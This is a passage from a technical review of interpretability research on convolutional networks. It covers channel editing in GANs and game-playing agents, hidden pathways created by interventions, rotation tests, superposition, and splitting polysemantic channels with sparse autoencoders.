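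Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, matched generator channels to objects by IoU, as Network Dissection does for classifiers. A channel can match an object without causing it to appear, they point out, so they also forced channels on and off. Their measure, the average causal effect, is the share of the tested area that shows the object with the channels on, minus the share with the channels off. If doors cover 9% of the area with the channels on and 1% with them off, the effect is 8 percentage points, which they divide by a figure for how common doors are. Objects tended to depend on more than one channel, so the researchers edited channels in groups. In a generator of living rooms, for example, 65 of one layer's 512 channels matched sofas.

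In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested a generator trained on photographs of churches. They took the 20 channels that best matched trees, out of 512 in an early layer, and set them to zero. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, except that walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. General damage to the picture would not produce this result. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other channels must also contribute to trees. Windows in a kitchen generator also depend on more than one channel, since it sometimes drew large windows while its best-known window channel was inactive.

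The researchers also activated the 20 channels that best matched doors, setting each to a level it normally exceeds at only 1% of positions. They did this at every position in 10,000 pictures and counted the new door pixels. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially in place of a window, and their size and style suited the building. Adding a door to a tree or the sky was nearly impossible.

The failures show that the 20 channels don't produce a door by themselves. Later layers combine their signal with information about the surroundings. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) traced the same edit through the later layers and found that it changed those layers more when applied to buildings than when applied near trees and sky. How the network suppresses the signal remained an open question. The edits are strong evidence that these groups of channels control trees and doors,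 but they don't show what any one channel in a group contributes.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent to hazards

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin while avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies. Researchers trained a convolutional network to play it from one small image at a time. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of its chance of finishing the level. The researchers used integrated gradients to attribute this estimate to channels in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to find a few weighted groups of channels that accounted for most of the attribution scores, and labelled each group by looking at the game images that activated it most.

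Each group defines a direction in the layer, and the researchers edited the next layer's weights to remove that direction's effect. In the toy layer from the first section, the activations (2, 0, 1) have a reading of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6), whose reading is 0. A direction can combine several channels, but nearly all the weight in each edited direction fell on one channel, so the edits were almost the same as removing single channels.

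The labels predict how each edited agent should fail. These are the shares of 10,000 levels that each version failed to complete, by cause:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

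Removing the buzzsaw direction made failures at buzzsaws more than 30 times as common and barely affected other failures. The other edit was less precise, since it made collisions with enemies moving right eight times as common, possibly because enemies can change direction.

The network also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed at them in 32.20% of levels, so the edit caused only about 40% of the increase in failures that invisible buzzsaws caused. Repeating the editing procedure never raised this share above about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

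The edits also do not show exactly what activates these directions. At one point, the network's estimate of success fell from 94% to 85% because it mistook the grey-blue crouching agent for a second buzzsaw. The direction labelled "coin" also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the image, which indicates that the agent is moving right at full speed. Removing that direction everywhere would remove both the coin signal and the speed signal, and the resulting failures could come from losing either one.

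### Redirecting agents in mazes and Sokoban

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In a layer about halfway through the network, the researchers found by eye that 11 of the 128 channels had high activations wherever the cheese was.

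One test of these channels replaced all 11 activation maps with maps from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, maps from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, while maps from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent. The researchers measured the agent's most likely move at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. Across 200 mazes, that move changed in 40% of cases when the maps came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when they came from one with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

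A second measure gave weaker results. The researchers averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every square of 30 mazes:

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the position of the cheese mattered only for the channels that track it, but about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than one would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position. They add that an average over the whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares.

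The researchers then tried to redirect the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had chosen by trying a range of values on one maze. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, although they had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to the target. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 have a product of 0.216, whose cube root is 0.6.

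In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. An agent that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a direct path of ten moves only about 1% of the time. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Targets far from the path to the top right corner were harder to reach.

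Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal. But the channels might only encode where the cheese is, with other parts of the network determining whether the agent goes there. The edits would redirect the agent in either case.

In a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, channels can indicate a direction of movement. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a convolutional network with memory and labelled 59 of its 96 memory channels as "path channels". High activation at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction or, for some channels, in one of several directions. Erasing the stored values of all 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the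 other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased.

The researchers then used the labels to change the agent's next move. The edits succeeded in 86.3% of cases for channels that track boxes and 53.2% for channels that track the agent, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. They succeeded in 99.7% of cases for four channels that pass the next move directly to the final layers. That rate is less informative, because almost any signal that favours "up" this close to the output will make the agent go up. The results for box channels are better evidence of a plan, since the network still has to turn the path of a box into a move. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four other networks trained in the same way.

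### One set of channels for several targets

The maze agent had only one object to find. Researchers extended this work to Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. They found that the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem.

The researchers placed the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze and recorded its path to an object at the end of one arm. At every step, they also recorded the network's activations with each of the other three objects in the first one's place, so the maze and the agent's position were identical in all four recordings. In the last two convolutional layers, each channel's mean activation rose and fell in almost the same way for all four objects, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931, but its level was consistently higher for some objects than for others.

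The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the agent made the same journey in all four recordings, and changes in its position would affect every recording in the same way. The difference in levels is more important, and it also shows how the inference from shared important channels can fail. A channel that averages 4 for the blue key and 6 for the gem may rank near the top for both, yet its level distinguishes them. These channels might share a general meaning, such as "something to collect", but not one as specific as "blue key".

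If the activation level indicates the agent's target, changing it should change where the agent goes. The researchers built a maze with one object in each of four arms and no locks, then added the same number to every activation in a layer. With nothing added, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 in the last convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way through the maze with these changes.

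The researchers attribute this to how activations change during the game. Many channels are strongly negative at places the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects the objects. The mean activation of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a positive number may therefore imitate a later stage, when the agent has the blue key and needs the green one. But this doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, which comes later still. The pattern also differed between layers. In the second layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object.

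A more specific edit tested whether negative activations mark places to visit. The researchers set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, without changing the maze. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. The edit also worked when they moved the objects, so it acted on places rather than particular objects. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent away from an arm, whatever it contained.

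The shared channels might also be mixtures of separate features for each object. To check, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the last two convolutional layers, with four times as many dictionary items as channels. The agent performed almost as well when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the layers' activations. But a single item, like a single channel, could redirect the agent to different objects at different values. The researchers conclude that the sharing isn't due to polysemantic channels. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because an autoencoder could reproduce a layer perfectly with two items per channel, one for positive values and one for negative values. Such an autoencoder would show the same sharing whether or not separate features existed.

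In the first layer, by contrast, five channels identified the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five others did so for the red key, and three for the gem. The network therefore starts with fairly specialised channels and combines their signals later, so a finding about how channels encode objects may hold for only one layer. The study also covers only one small network, mostly at a single point in training, and the details of individual channels changed as training continued.

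The researchers are cautious about another edit, which set one channel at one position to a chosen value. Different values sent the agent to different objects, as expected if the level identifies the object. But most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. They say such edits exploit structure in the network's weights and do not reproduce its normal behaviour. They put more trust in setting activations to zero, which is a normal value.

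### When an edit is only a lever

An edit can produce the predicted result through a part of the network that real inputs never use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this a hidden pathway. In their example, a layer has four activations, and a positive score means class A. One of the units that contribute to the score computes

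ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

This unit outputs zero for every real input: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) from class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) from class B. To turn a B input into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The input (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output rises to 0.5. This alone makes the score positive, so the edit succeeds through a unit that is never active for a real member of class A.

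An edit can produce an abnormal combination of activations even if it keeps each channel within its normal range. Suppose the activations of two channels always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). One image can give (1, 0) and another (0, 1), but combining the first value from one with the second value from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also stress that many abnormal activations are harmless, for example if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Whether they matter depends on the claim the edit is meant to support.

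Harmful cases are hard to tell from harmless ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models, checked that these stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt they tested, and then looked for edits that succeeded only because of the added pathways. In a task about gendered pronouns, common measures of how far an edit had moved the activations from normal were worse than chance at identifying these edits. Methods that search for the most effective edit were especially likely to use the added pathways. When the pathways pushed single units outside their normal range, they accounted for 81% to 100% of one method's successes in the pronoun task.

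The problem may be less common in unmodified models. In two of the three families of unmodified language models they checked, Liu and Chen found almost no successful edits that depended on units outside their normal range. In the third, about 30% of successful edits in one task depended on such units when Liu and Chen barred the search from the direction the model normally uses. These rates may not carry over to convolutional networks. Still, a researcher who tries many values and keeps the one that works best, as with the 5.5 in the maze network, has to consider the same risk.

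The best evidence of what a channel normally encodes comes from activations that the network itself produces in known circumstances. Mini and colleagues used such activations when they resampled from mazes with the cheese in the same place and in different places. This comparison is better evidence about the channels than their more striking edit to a single activation. Setting activations to zero in the Heist network provides similar evidence, because they approach zero in a real game once the agent has collected an object. The offsets control the agent well but are weaker evidence of what the channels encode. They don't show that a higher average activation means "green key", since in another layer it leads the agent to the red key.

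Comparing an edit with the real change it is meant to imitate, such as moving the cheese or hiding the buzzsaws, also helps show whether the edited channels encode the feature. In both cases, the edit had a similar but weaker effect, which suggests that the channels carry part of the information the network normally uses. If an edit had a much stronger effect than the real change, or a different one, it would be more likely that the channels can change the network's output without encoding the feature.

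Even a perfect match would not show whether a channel or direction responds to an object or only to its appearance, as with beds and linen. CoinRun draws its enemies in several ways, but all of them have white trails, so the enemy direction could be responding to the trails. The image generators provide better evidence on this point. In a generator of dining rooms, Bau and colleagues found a channel that matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles, with an IoU of 34%. The door channels also produced different doors on different buildings, so they do not encode only one pattern of pixels.

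## Single channels compared with other directions

In most of the editing experiments, researchers had to change several channels at once, such as the 20 that produced doors. Each of those channels may have its own meaning, or doors may correspond to a direction in the layer that combines the 20 channels, none of which means much by itself. To test whether channels are special, researchers repeat their measurements on other directions in the same layer. Channels match concepts far better than random directions do, but usually worse than directions fitted to the data.

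### Random directions that look meaningful

Early studies of single units assumed that units were the right directions to inspect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this assumption on AlexNet and on a small network trained on handwritten digits. They listed the images that most activated single units and those that most activated random directions, which give every unit a random weight. In both cases, the images within each list resembled one another. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and that single units are no better to inspect than random directions.

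But they made the comparison by eye, from only about ten images per direction. They described one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", although nearly all of its images showed the digit 2 and would fit many other descriptions. A trained layer gives similar images similar activations, so almost any direction will look meaningful when judged this way.

### Rotating a layer

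In 2017, Bau and colleagues counted matching concepts instead of judging them by eye. A randomly rotated layer should match as many concepts as the original if concepts appear along most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues thought, but fewer if training aligns concepts with channels.

Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet scene classifier and replaced them with 256 random perpendicular directions. They ran Network Dissection on each direction as if it were a channel, and counted the different concepts that matched at least one direction with an IoU above 4%. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. They also rotated the layer in small steps, and the count fell as the rotation grew.

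The rotation mixed the channels together without destroying any information, since a network that reversed it before the next layer would give exactly the same answers. Suppose an object covers 1% of all positions and a channel's marked region covers 0.5%, all of it on that object. The IoU is 50%. If mixing spreads the marked region evenly over ten such objects, the IoU with each one is 0.05 / (0.5 + 1 − 0.05), or about 3.4%, and the direction no longer matches any of them.

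This is strong evidence that channels are not arbitrary directions. In a layer with 256 channels, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, so it will almost always miss a meaningful one. Channels would miss just as often if they were unrelated to the layer's meaningful directions. However, the test can't show that channels are the best directions, because a slightly different basis might match even more concepts, and random rotations would be very unlikely to produce it.

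In their longer 2017 paper, Zhou and colleagues found that rotation also reduced the number of matches in a second network. For most concepts they compared, the best single channel had a higher IoU than the best direction in the rotated layer. They describe this as single units matching concepts better than linear combinations do, but the result applies only to random combinations.

### Removing rotated directions

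Network Dissection measures what a direction responds to. In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues tested whether channels are also special in how the network uses them. They removed one random direction from a layer by rotating the layer, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating the layer back. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from removing one channel, in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last block of an 18-layer ResNet.

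Removing a channel generally caused a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class than removing a random direction. The drop in overall accuracy was also larger, but only very slightly. The information in a channel therefore matters to a few classes, rather than being spread thinly over many as it is in a random direction.

Differences in activity could explain part of this result. A layer's squared activations add up to the same total in any basis of perpendicular directions, so removing a channel and removing a rotated direction take out the same amount on average. But a random mixture of hundreds of channels has close to average activity, whereas some single channels are far more active, and removing those may cause a few of the largest drops. On the other hand, removing a rotated direction can leave some activations negative, which never happens after ReLU. This should make the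 removal more harmful, so the comparison is partly biased against the channels.

### Why ReLU can favour channels

Aligning features with channels can have an advantage in training because ReLU acts on each channel separately. If a network's layers only took weighted sums, this alignment would have no advantage, because the next layer's weights could be adjusted to compensate for any rotation of a layer.

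Rotating channel values before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards would change what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns the values (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees first gives (0.71, −2.12), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0), and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5). ReLU can also remove weak signals of a feature that has its own channel, but if two features share a channel, ReLU acts on their sum, so they can't have separate cut-offs.

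A privileged basis is one that the network's design encourages features to align with. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain why some layers have interpretable units.

If channels are privileged, networks trained separately might learn similar ones. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this with copies of a 20-layer ResNet that started from different random weights. Channels matched significantly better between copies before a random rotation than after it, and the match weakened gradually as the rotation increased. The same trend appeared between networks that had different designs or were trained on different images.

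This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's list of concepts. It also goes beyond what *Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls weak alignment, in which weighted sums and constants can convert one network's activations into the other's. Strong alignment requires each channel to be a rescaled copy of a channel in the other network. The ResNets fall between the two, since their channels are similar but not identical. Two networks could still learn the same uninterpretable channels, so a match between them doesn't show that the channels encode objects.

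### Combinations fitted to a concept

Comparing the best channel for a concept with the best direction a researcher can find is a harder test than comparing it with random directions. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) ran this harder test on AlexNet in *Net2Vec*, using the labelled images from Network Dissection. For segmentation, they learned a weight for every channel in a layer so that the weighted sum of the channels' marked regions would cover the object. For classification, they learned weights on each channel's mean activation to predict whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. They chose the weights and the best single channel on one set of images and compared them on another.

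The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel:

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (682 concepts) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classification (1,189 concepts) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less surprising than they look, because a single channel is itself a combination with one nonzero weight. The best combination therefore cannot do worse than the best channel on the images used to choose it. It can do worse on new images only if its weights were learned poorly, and most of the cases where this happened involved concepts with few example images or very small objects.

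In the ordinary classifiers tested, combinations of channels did roughly two to four times as well as single channels, and in networks trained without labels, five to six times as well. Segmentation in AlexNet's last convolutional layer worked best with about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours, so segmenting a typical object takes more than one channel but not the whole layer.

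Fong and Vedaldi also scored each photograph separately, instead of adding up the overlap across all of them. For dogs, the best single channel had an IoU of zero on many photographs, often because no activation exceeded its threshold. The combination of channels produced sensible outlines even on many of the photographs where it scored relatively low. The single channel's zeros are another example of low hit rates, a problem that using more channels partly solves.

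A combination of channels can perform better than a single channel without being a purer representation of the object. In the classification task, the weights for "bedroom" were most similar to those for "headboard", "bed" and "pillow", with cosine similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.84 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A direction fitted to photographs of beds can improve its score by using channels that respond to pillows or linen. It might also use information that later layers ignore. A fitted direction therefore needs the same tests as a channel, including photographs that show beds and linen separately and an experiment that removes the direction.

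A failed search among single channels is also weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network in which no single hidden unit corresponds to either of its two inputs. After a rotation, the first two hidden dimensions equal the first and second inputs, respectively. Someone who tested only the original units would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't keep the inputs separate.

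### Two ways to share the work

Individual channels can be meaningful even if many of them help to identify beds. Anthropic, an AI company, distinguishes two ideas behind the phrase "distributed representation", which it calls composition and superposition. In composition, a layer might represent a white bed with one channel for white and another for beds, so each channel has a clear meaning. In superposition, features have overlapping directions, so single channels respond to unrelated things.

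Some of Fong and Vedaldi's examples look like composition. One channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer was among the best for sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responded to the torsos of farm animals. A torso channel can help identify all three animals and still encode a single feature. Some channels also had to be the best match for more than one concept, because there were 682 concepts and only 256 channels.

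Other units are harder to explain this way. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generated synthetic images for units in AlexNet's fully connected layers and found one unit whose image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* claims that every serious attempt to interpret the neurons of realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones. It cites a car detector in InceptionV1 that connects to many polysemantic channels, including some that seem to detect dogs.

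Polysemantic channels don't prove that a layer uses superposition. If a two-channel layer represented beds along (0.71, 0.71) and airplanes along (−0.71, 0.71), its second channel would respond to both. A rotation would separate them, because the layer would have only two features for two channels. In superposition, a layer has more features than channels, so no rotation can give every feature its own coordinate.

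### Three features in two channels

Suppose two channels have to represent beds, airplanes and clocks. The layer can use the direction (1, 0) for beds, (0, 1) for airplanes and (0.7, 0.7) for clocks. The first channel then responds to beds and clocks, and the second to airplanes and clocks. If the channels' activations are a and b, three units in the next layer can usually identify the object:

| Photograph | a, b | Bed unit: ReLU(a − b) | Airplane unit: ReLU(b − a) | Clock unit: ReLU(a + b − 1) |
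|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Airplane | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bed and airplane | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works when each object appears alone, but a bed next to an airplane registers as a clock. If beds and airplanes almost never appear together, the network loses little from this error, and it can represent a third feature.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements when features are rare. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Most photographs also contain no beds, airplanes or clocks, so superposition is plausible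 in image classifiers, but these small networks don't show how much of it a real classifier has.

Superposition also complicates the idea that directions are the right units of analysis. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch units in later layers on or off. In the example above, a very strong bed signal of (2, 0) activates the bed unit, but it also gives the clock unit a value of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. This signal has the same direction as an ordinary bed signal, but the next layer responds to it differently. A description of what a direction encodes may therefore hold only for a certain range of activations.

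### A channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers

Channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found it by looking for channels with high attributions for more than one ImageNet class. A channel can be important to two classes because they share a feature, as different breeds of dog do, or because it responds to two unrelated features. The researchers distinguished these cases by looking at what activated the channel.

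For digital clocks and cauliflowers, the researchers computed how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to channel 1660, averaged over each class's training images. Classes that activate a channel through the same feature should have similar lists of contributions. The cosine similarity between these two lists was 0.47, just below the cut-off of 0.5 that the researchers used to define polysemanticity. So the two classes activate the channel in largely different ways, but some of its inputs respond to both, and the classes may share a visual pattern.

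The researchers used the same contributions to split the channel. Suppose its input is the sum of three signals, D from channels that matter mainly for digital clocks, C from channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and S from channels that matter similarly for both. They replaced it with three channels:

- a clock channel that receives D + S
- a cauliflower channel that receives C + S
- a residual channel that receives S

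Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives D + C + S, the original input, so the network's answers stay the same.

On new photographs of digital clocks, the clock channel had about the same activations as the original channel, while the cauliflower channel was mostly inactive. Photographs of cauliflowers produced the opposite pattern. The researchers then split each of the layer's channels that met their definition. For images of the first class, the first new channel's activation averaged 114% of the original's and the second's averaged −9%. For images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%. The residual channels' activations were close to zero.

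This is good evidence that many of these channels add together signals that the previous layer keeps mostly separate. But the rest of the original network receives only the sum. Activity in channel 1660 doesn't distinguish a photograph of a clock from one of a cauliflower, so the final layer has to use other channels to separate them. The split therefore explains what activates the channel better than what information the channel passes to later layers.

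Channel 1660 is important for recognising both digital clocks and cauliflowers, which also shows that classes can share an important channel without having similar meanings. The method can miss cases like this within a class, because it compares class labels rather than objects or parts. It also handles only two features at a time.

### Splitting channels without class labels

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for class labels. The method collects the positions across many images where a unit is most active. At each position, it multiplies the previous layer's activations by the unit's weights to find what each input contributed. It then groups positions with similar contributions and creates a subunit for each group.

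One unit in DINOv2, a vision transformer, responded to dogs, violins and oceans, and the method splits it into one subunit for each group. If an input to the unit contributes mainly to the ocean group, its whole weight goes to the ocean subunit. If it contributes about equally to all three groups, each subunit gets a third of the weight. The subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, so the subunits' activations sum exactly to the unit's activation before ReLU. Unlike Hesse and colleagues' method, this one doesn't need a residual channel.

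The images that activated each subunit were more alike than those that activated the original unit, which is evidence that the subunits are meaningful. Exact reconstruction is not evidence of this, because dividing the weights at random would also preserve the sum. On measures of how closely each part corresponds to a single concept, DUNE matched or outperformed other methods on several models. But its groups come from the strongest activations, so it may miss features that activate the unit more weakly.

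Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure how polysemantic a channel is. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each channel in a ResNet-50, represented them with CLIP and sorted them into two to five clusters. They then scored how well separated the clusters were, how closely the clusters followed class labels, and how clearly a word or phrase described each one. They compared each score with what they would expect by chance, then multiplied the three to get their index.

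Testing against chance is sound, but the test for separation doesn't work. It rotates all 50 CLIP representations together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the patches form the same clusters as before. Rotation works as a control in Network Dissection because that method measures one coordinate at a time, and rotation changes what each coordinate responds to. The tests for the other two scores don't have this flaw because they shuffle labels and text.

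The index was much higher in the network's last block than in the block before it. Gupta and Kumar interpret this as polysemanticity increasing with depth. It could also mean that clusters in later layers are easier to name, since a channel that responded to two unrelated textures would get a low score if neither texture matched a class or a common word. Gupta and Kumar also pasted patches into other images, and patches that matched one of a channel's clusters raised its activation more than control patches did. This suggests that the channel responds to those patches, but doesn't show that the clusters are unrelated features.

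### Learned dictionaries

Splitting one channel at a time can't recover a feature that is spread over many channels. A sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, looks for features in the whole layer at once. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × mean size of the weights,

where λ sets how strongly it prefers a few active directions to many.

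In the layer with two channels and three features, the autoencoder could describe a clock's activations, (0.7, 0.7), as 0.7 of the bed direction plus 0.7 of the airplane direction, for a total weight of 1.4. Training favours a dictionary that also contains the clock direction, because it can describe the same activations with a single weight of 1. But the same preference for smaller total weights can produce a sparse description that is wrong. When a bed and an airplane appear together, the autoencoder can describe their activations, (1, 1), as about 1.4 of the clock direction, while the correct description has a total weight of 2.

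Some of the best evidence from convolutional networks comes from InceptionV1, where Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find curve detectors for orientations that no single channel covered (see the section on synthetic images). This is a demanding test because the known curve detectors show what the missing ones should look like. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers, which suggests that even the best direction in one layer may capture only part of a feature.

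Sparse autoencoders don't always separate features cleanly. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained one on the last convolutional layer of an aircraft classifier, with 8,192 dictionary items for 768 channels. The autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations, and some items seemed to respond to fuselage windows or biplane struts. Another responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s. Despite the large dictionary, some items were polysemantic or combined a part with its surroundings.

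Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared channels with learned directions by testing people. They found the directions in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 using non-negative matrix factorisation. Its directions and weights can't be negative, which suits activations after ReLU. In three experiments, 481 participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel or a direction, then chose which of two new images showed the same pattern.

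Participants did better with learned directions than with channels in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The learned directions in ResNet-50 combined more channels than those in VGG-16 did, which suggests more superposition. ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG-16 when participants saw learned directions, but not when they saw channels. This complicates the earlier finding that newer networks are no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, because that comparison used single units. However, these results don't show that the learned directions are better detectors, since the nine images came from the 150 that activated each direction most.

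Other ways of measuring interpretability may give different answers. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on sparse autoencoders for vision transformers. For one of them, a language model describes what an item responds to and then predicts its activations from the description. The standard measures didn't correlate with this one or with each other. The study didn't include convolutional networks, but it is a good reason to distrust claims that a dictionary is more interpretable when they rest on a single score.

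### Comparing networks after untangling them

If two networks learn the same features but mix them differently, comparing them channel by channel will make them look less alike than they are. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives an example in which a channel in one network carries a single feature and a channel in another mixes that feature equally with two others. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the two channels is only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

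Longon and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s trained from different random weights. They paired the networks' channels to get the highest average correlation, then did the same with the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on each network. The latents matched better than the channels in a deep layer but worse in a middle layer. The researchers suggest that the middle layer's simpler features were already fairly separate, so the autoencoders added errors without much benefit.

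The deep-layer result is consistent with superposition hiding features that both networks share. But nobody knows the true features of a ResNet-50, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders might have created new representations that happen to match. In small networks with known features, the match improved for layers of 16 and 32 units but worsened for layers of 8, perhaps because the smallest networks had stored different features.

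This doesn't contradict Khosla and Williams's finding that channels match better across networks than rotated directions do. Two networks can have partly aligned channels and still match better once their features are separated. They might also learn similar mixtures of features, in which case matching channels would be polysemantic in both.

### Imperfect units or the wrong units

Researchers who study single channels can accept most of the evidence for distributed coding, because they need only claim that enough channels are interpretable to make inspecting them worthwhile. Bau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their method relies on interpretable units emerging during training, and they called training networks with better-separated units an open problem. Channels also have a practical advantage over fitted directions, because the network determines them. A fitted direction depends on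 the concept labels or dictionary size a researcher chooses, and an autoencoder introduces its own errors.

Net2Vec offers some support for this view. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, channels with a higher IoU for a concept also tended to get larger weights in the combination, a correlation that was statistically significant for 82% of concepts. Fong and Vedaldi suggest dividing the best channel's IoU by the combination's to measure how much of the concept the channel captures. If the channel scores 9% and the combination 27%, the channel captures about a third. By this measure, the best channel is often a real part of the layer's representation of the concept, but far from all of it.

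Critics reply that a privileged basis is still the wrong basis to use if features don't align with it. A researcher who inspects only channels will miss features that no channel represents clearly, such as the missing curves, and may give one name to a channel that mixes several features. The problem is probably worst in deep layers, where people most want to find objects. Colin and colleagues also warn that comparing networks by their channels can make the network with more superposition look less interpretable, even if its features are clearer.

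The critics have the stronger case against the claim that a single channel is the right place to look, because beating random directions shows only that a channel is better than an arbitrary choice. But they haven't shown that single channels are useless, and the importance of single channels varies between layers and networks. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout in the last convolutional layer, single channels mattered less in that layer and more in the one before it. A claim that a channel encodes beds therefore requires comparing it with directions fitted to beds in the same layer of the same network. If a fitted direction detects far more beds, including bare frames, and removing it impairs bedroom recognition more, the channel is only part of the network's representation of beds.

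## Controls for artefacts

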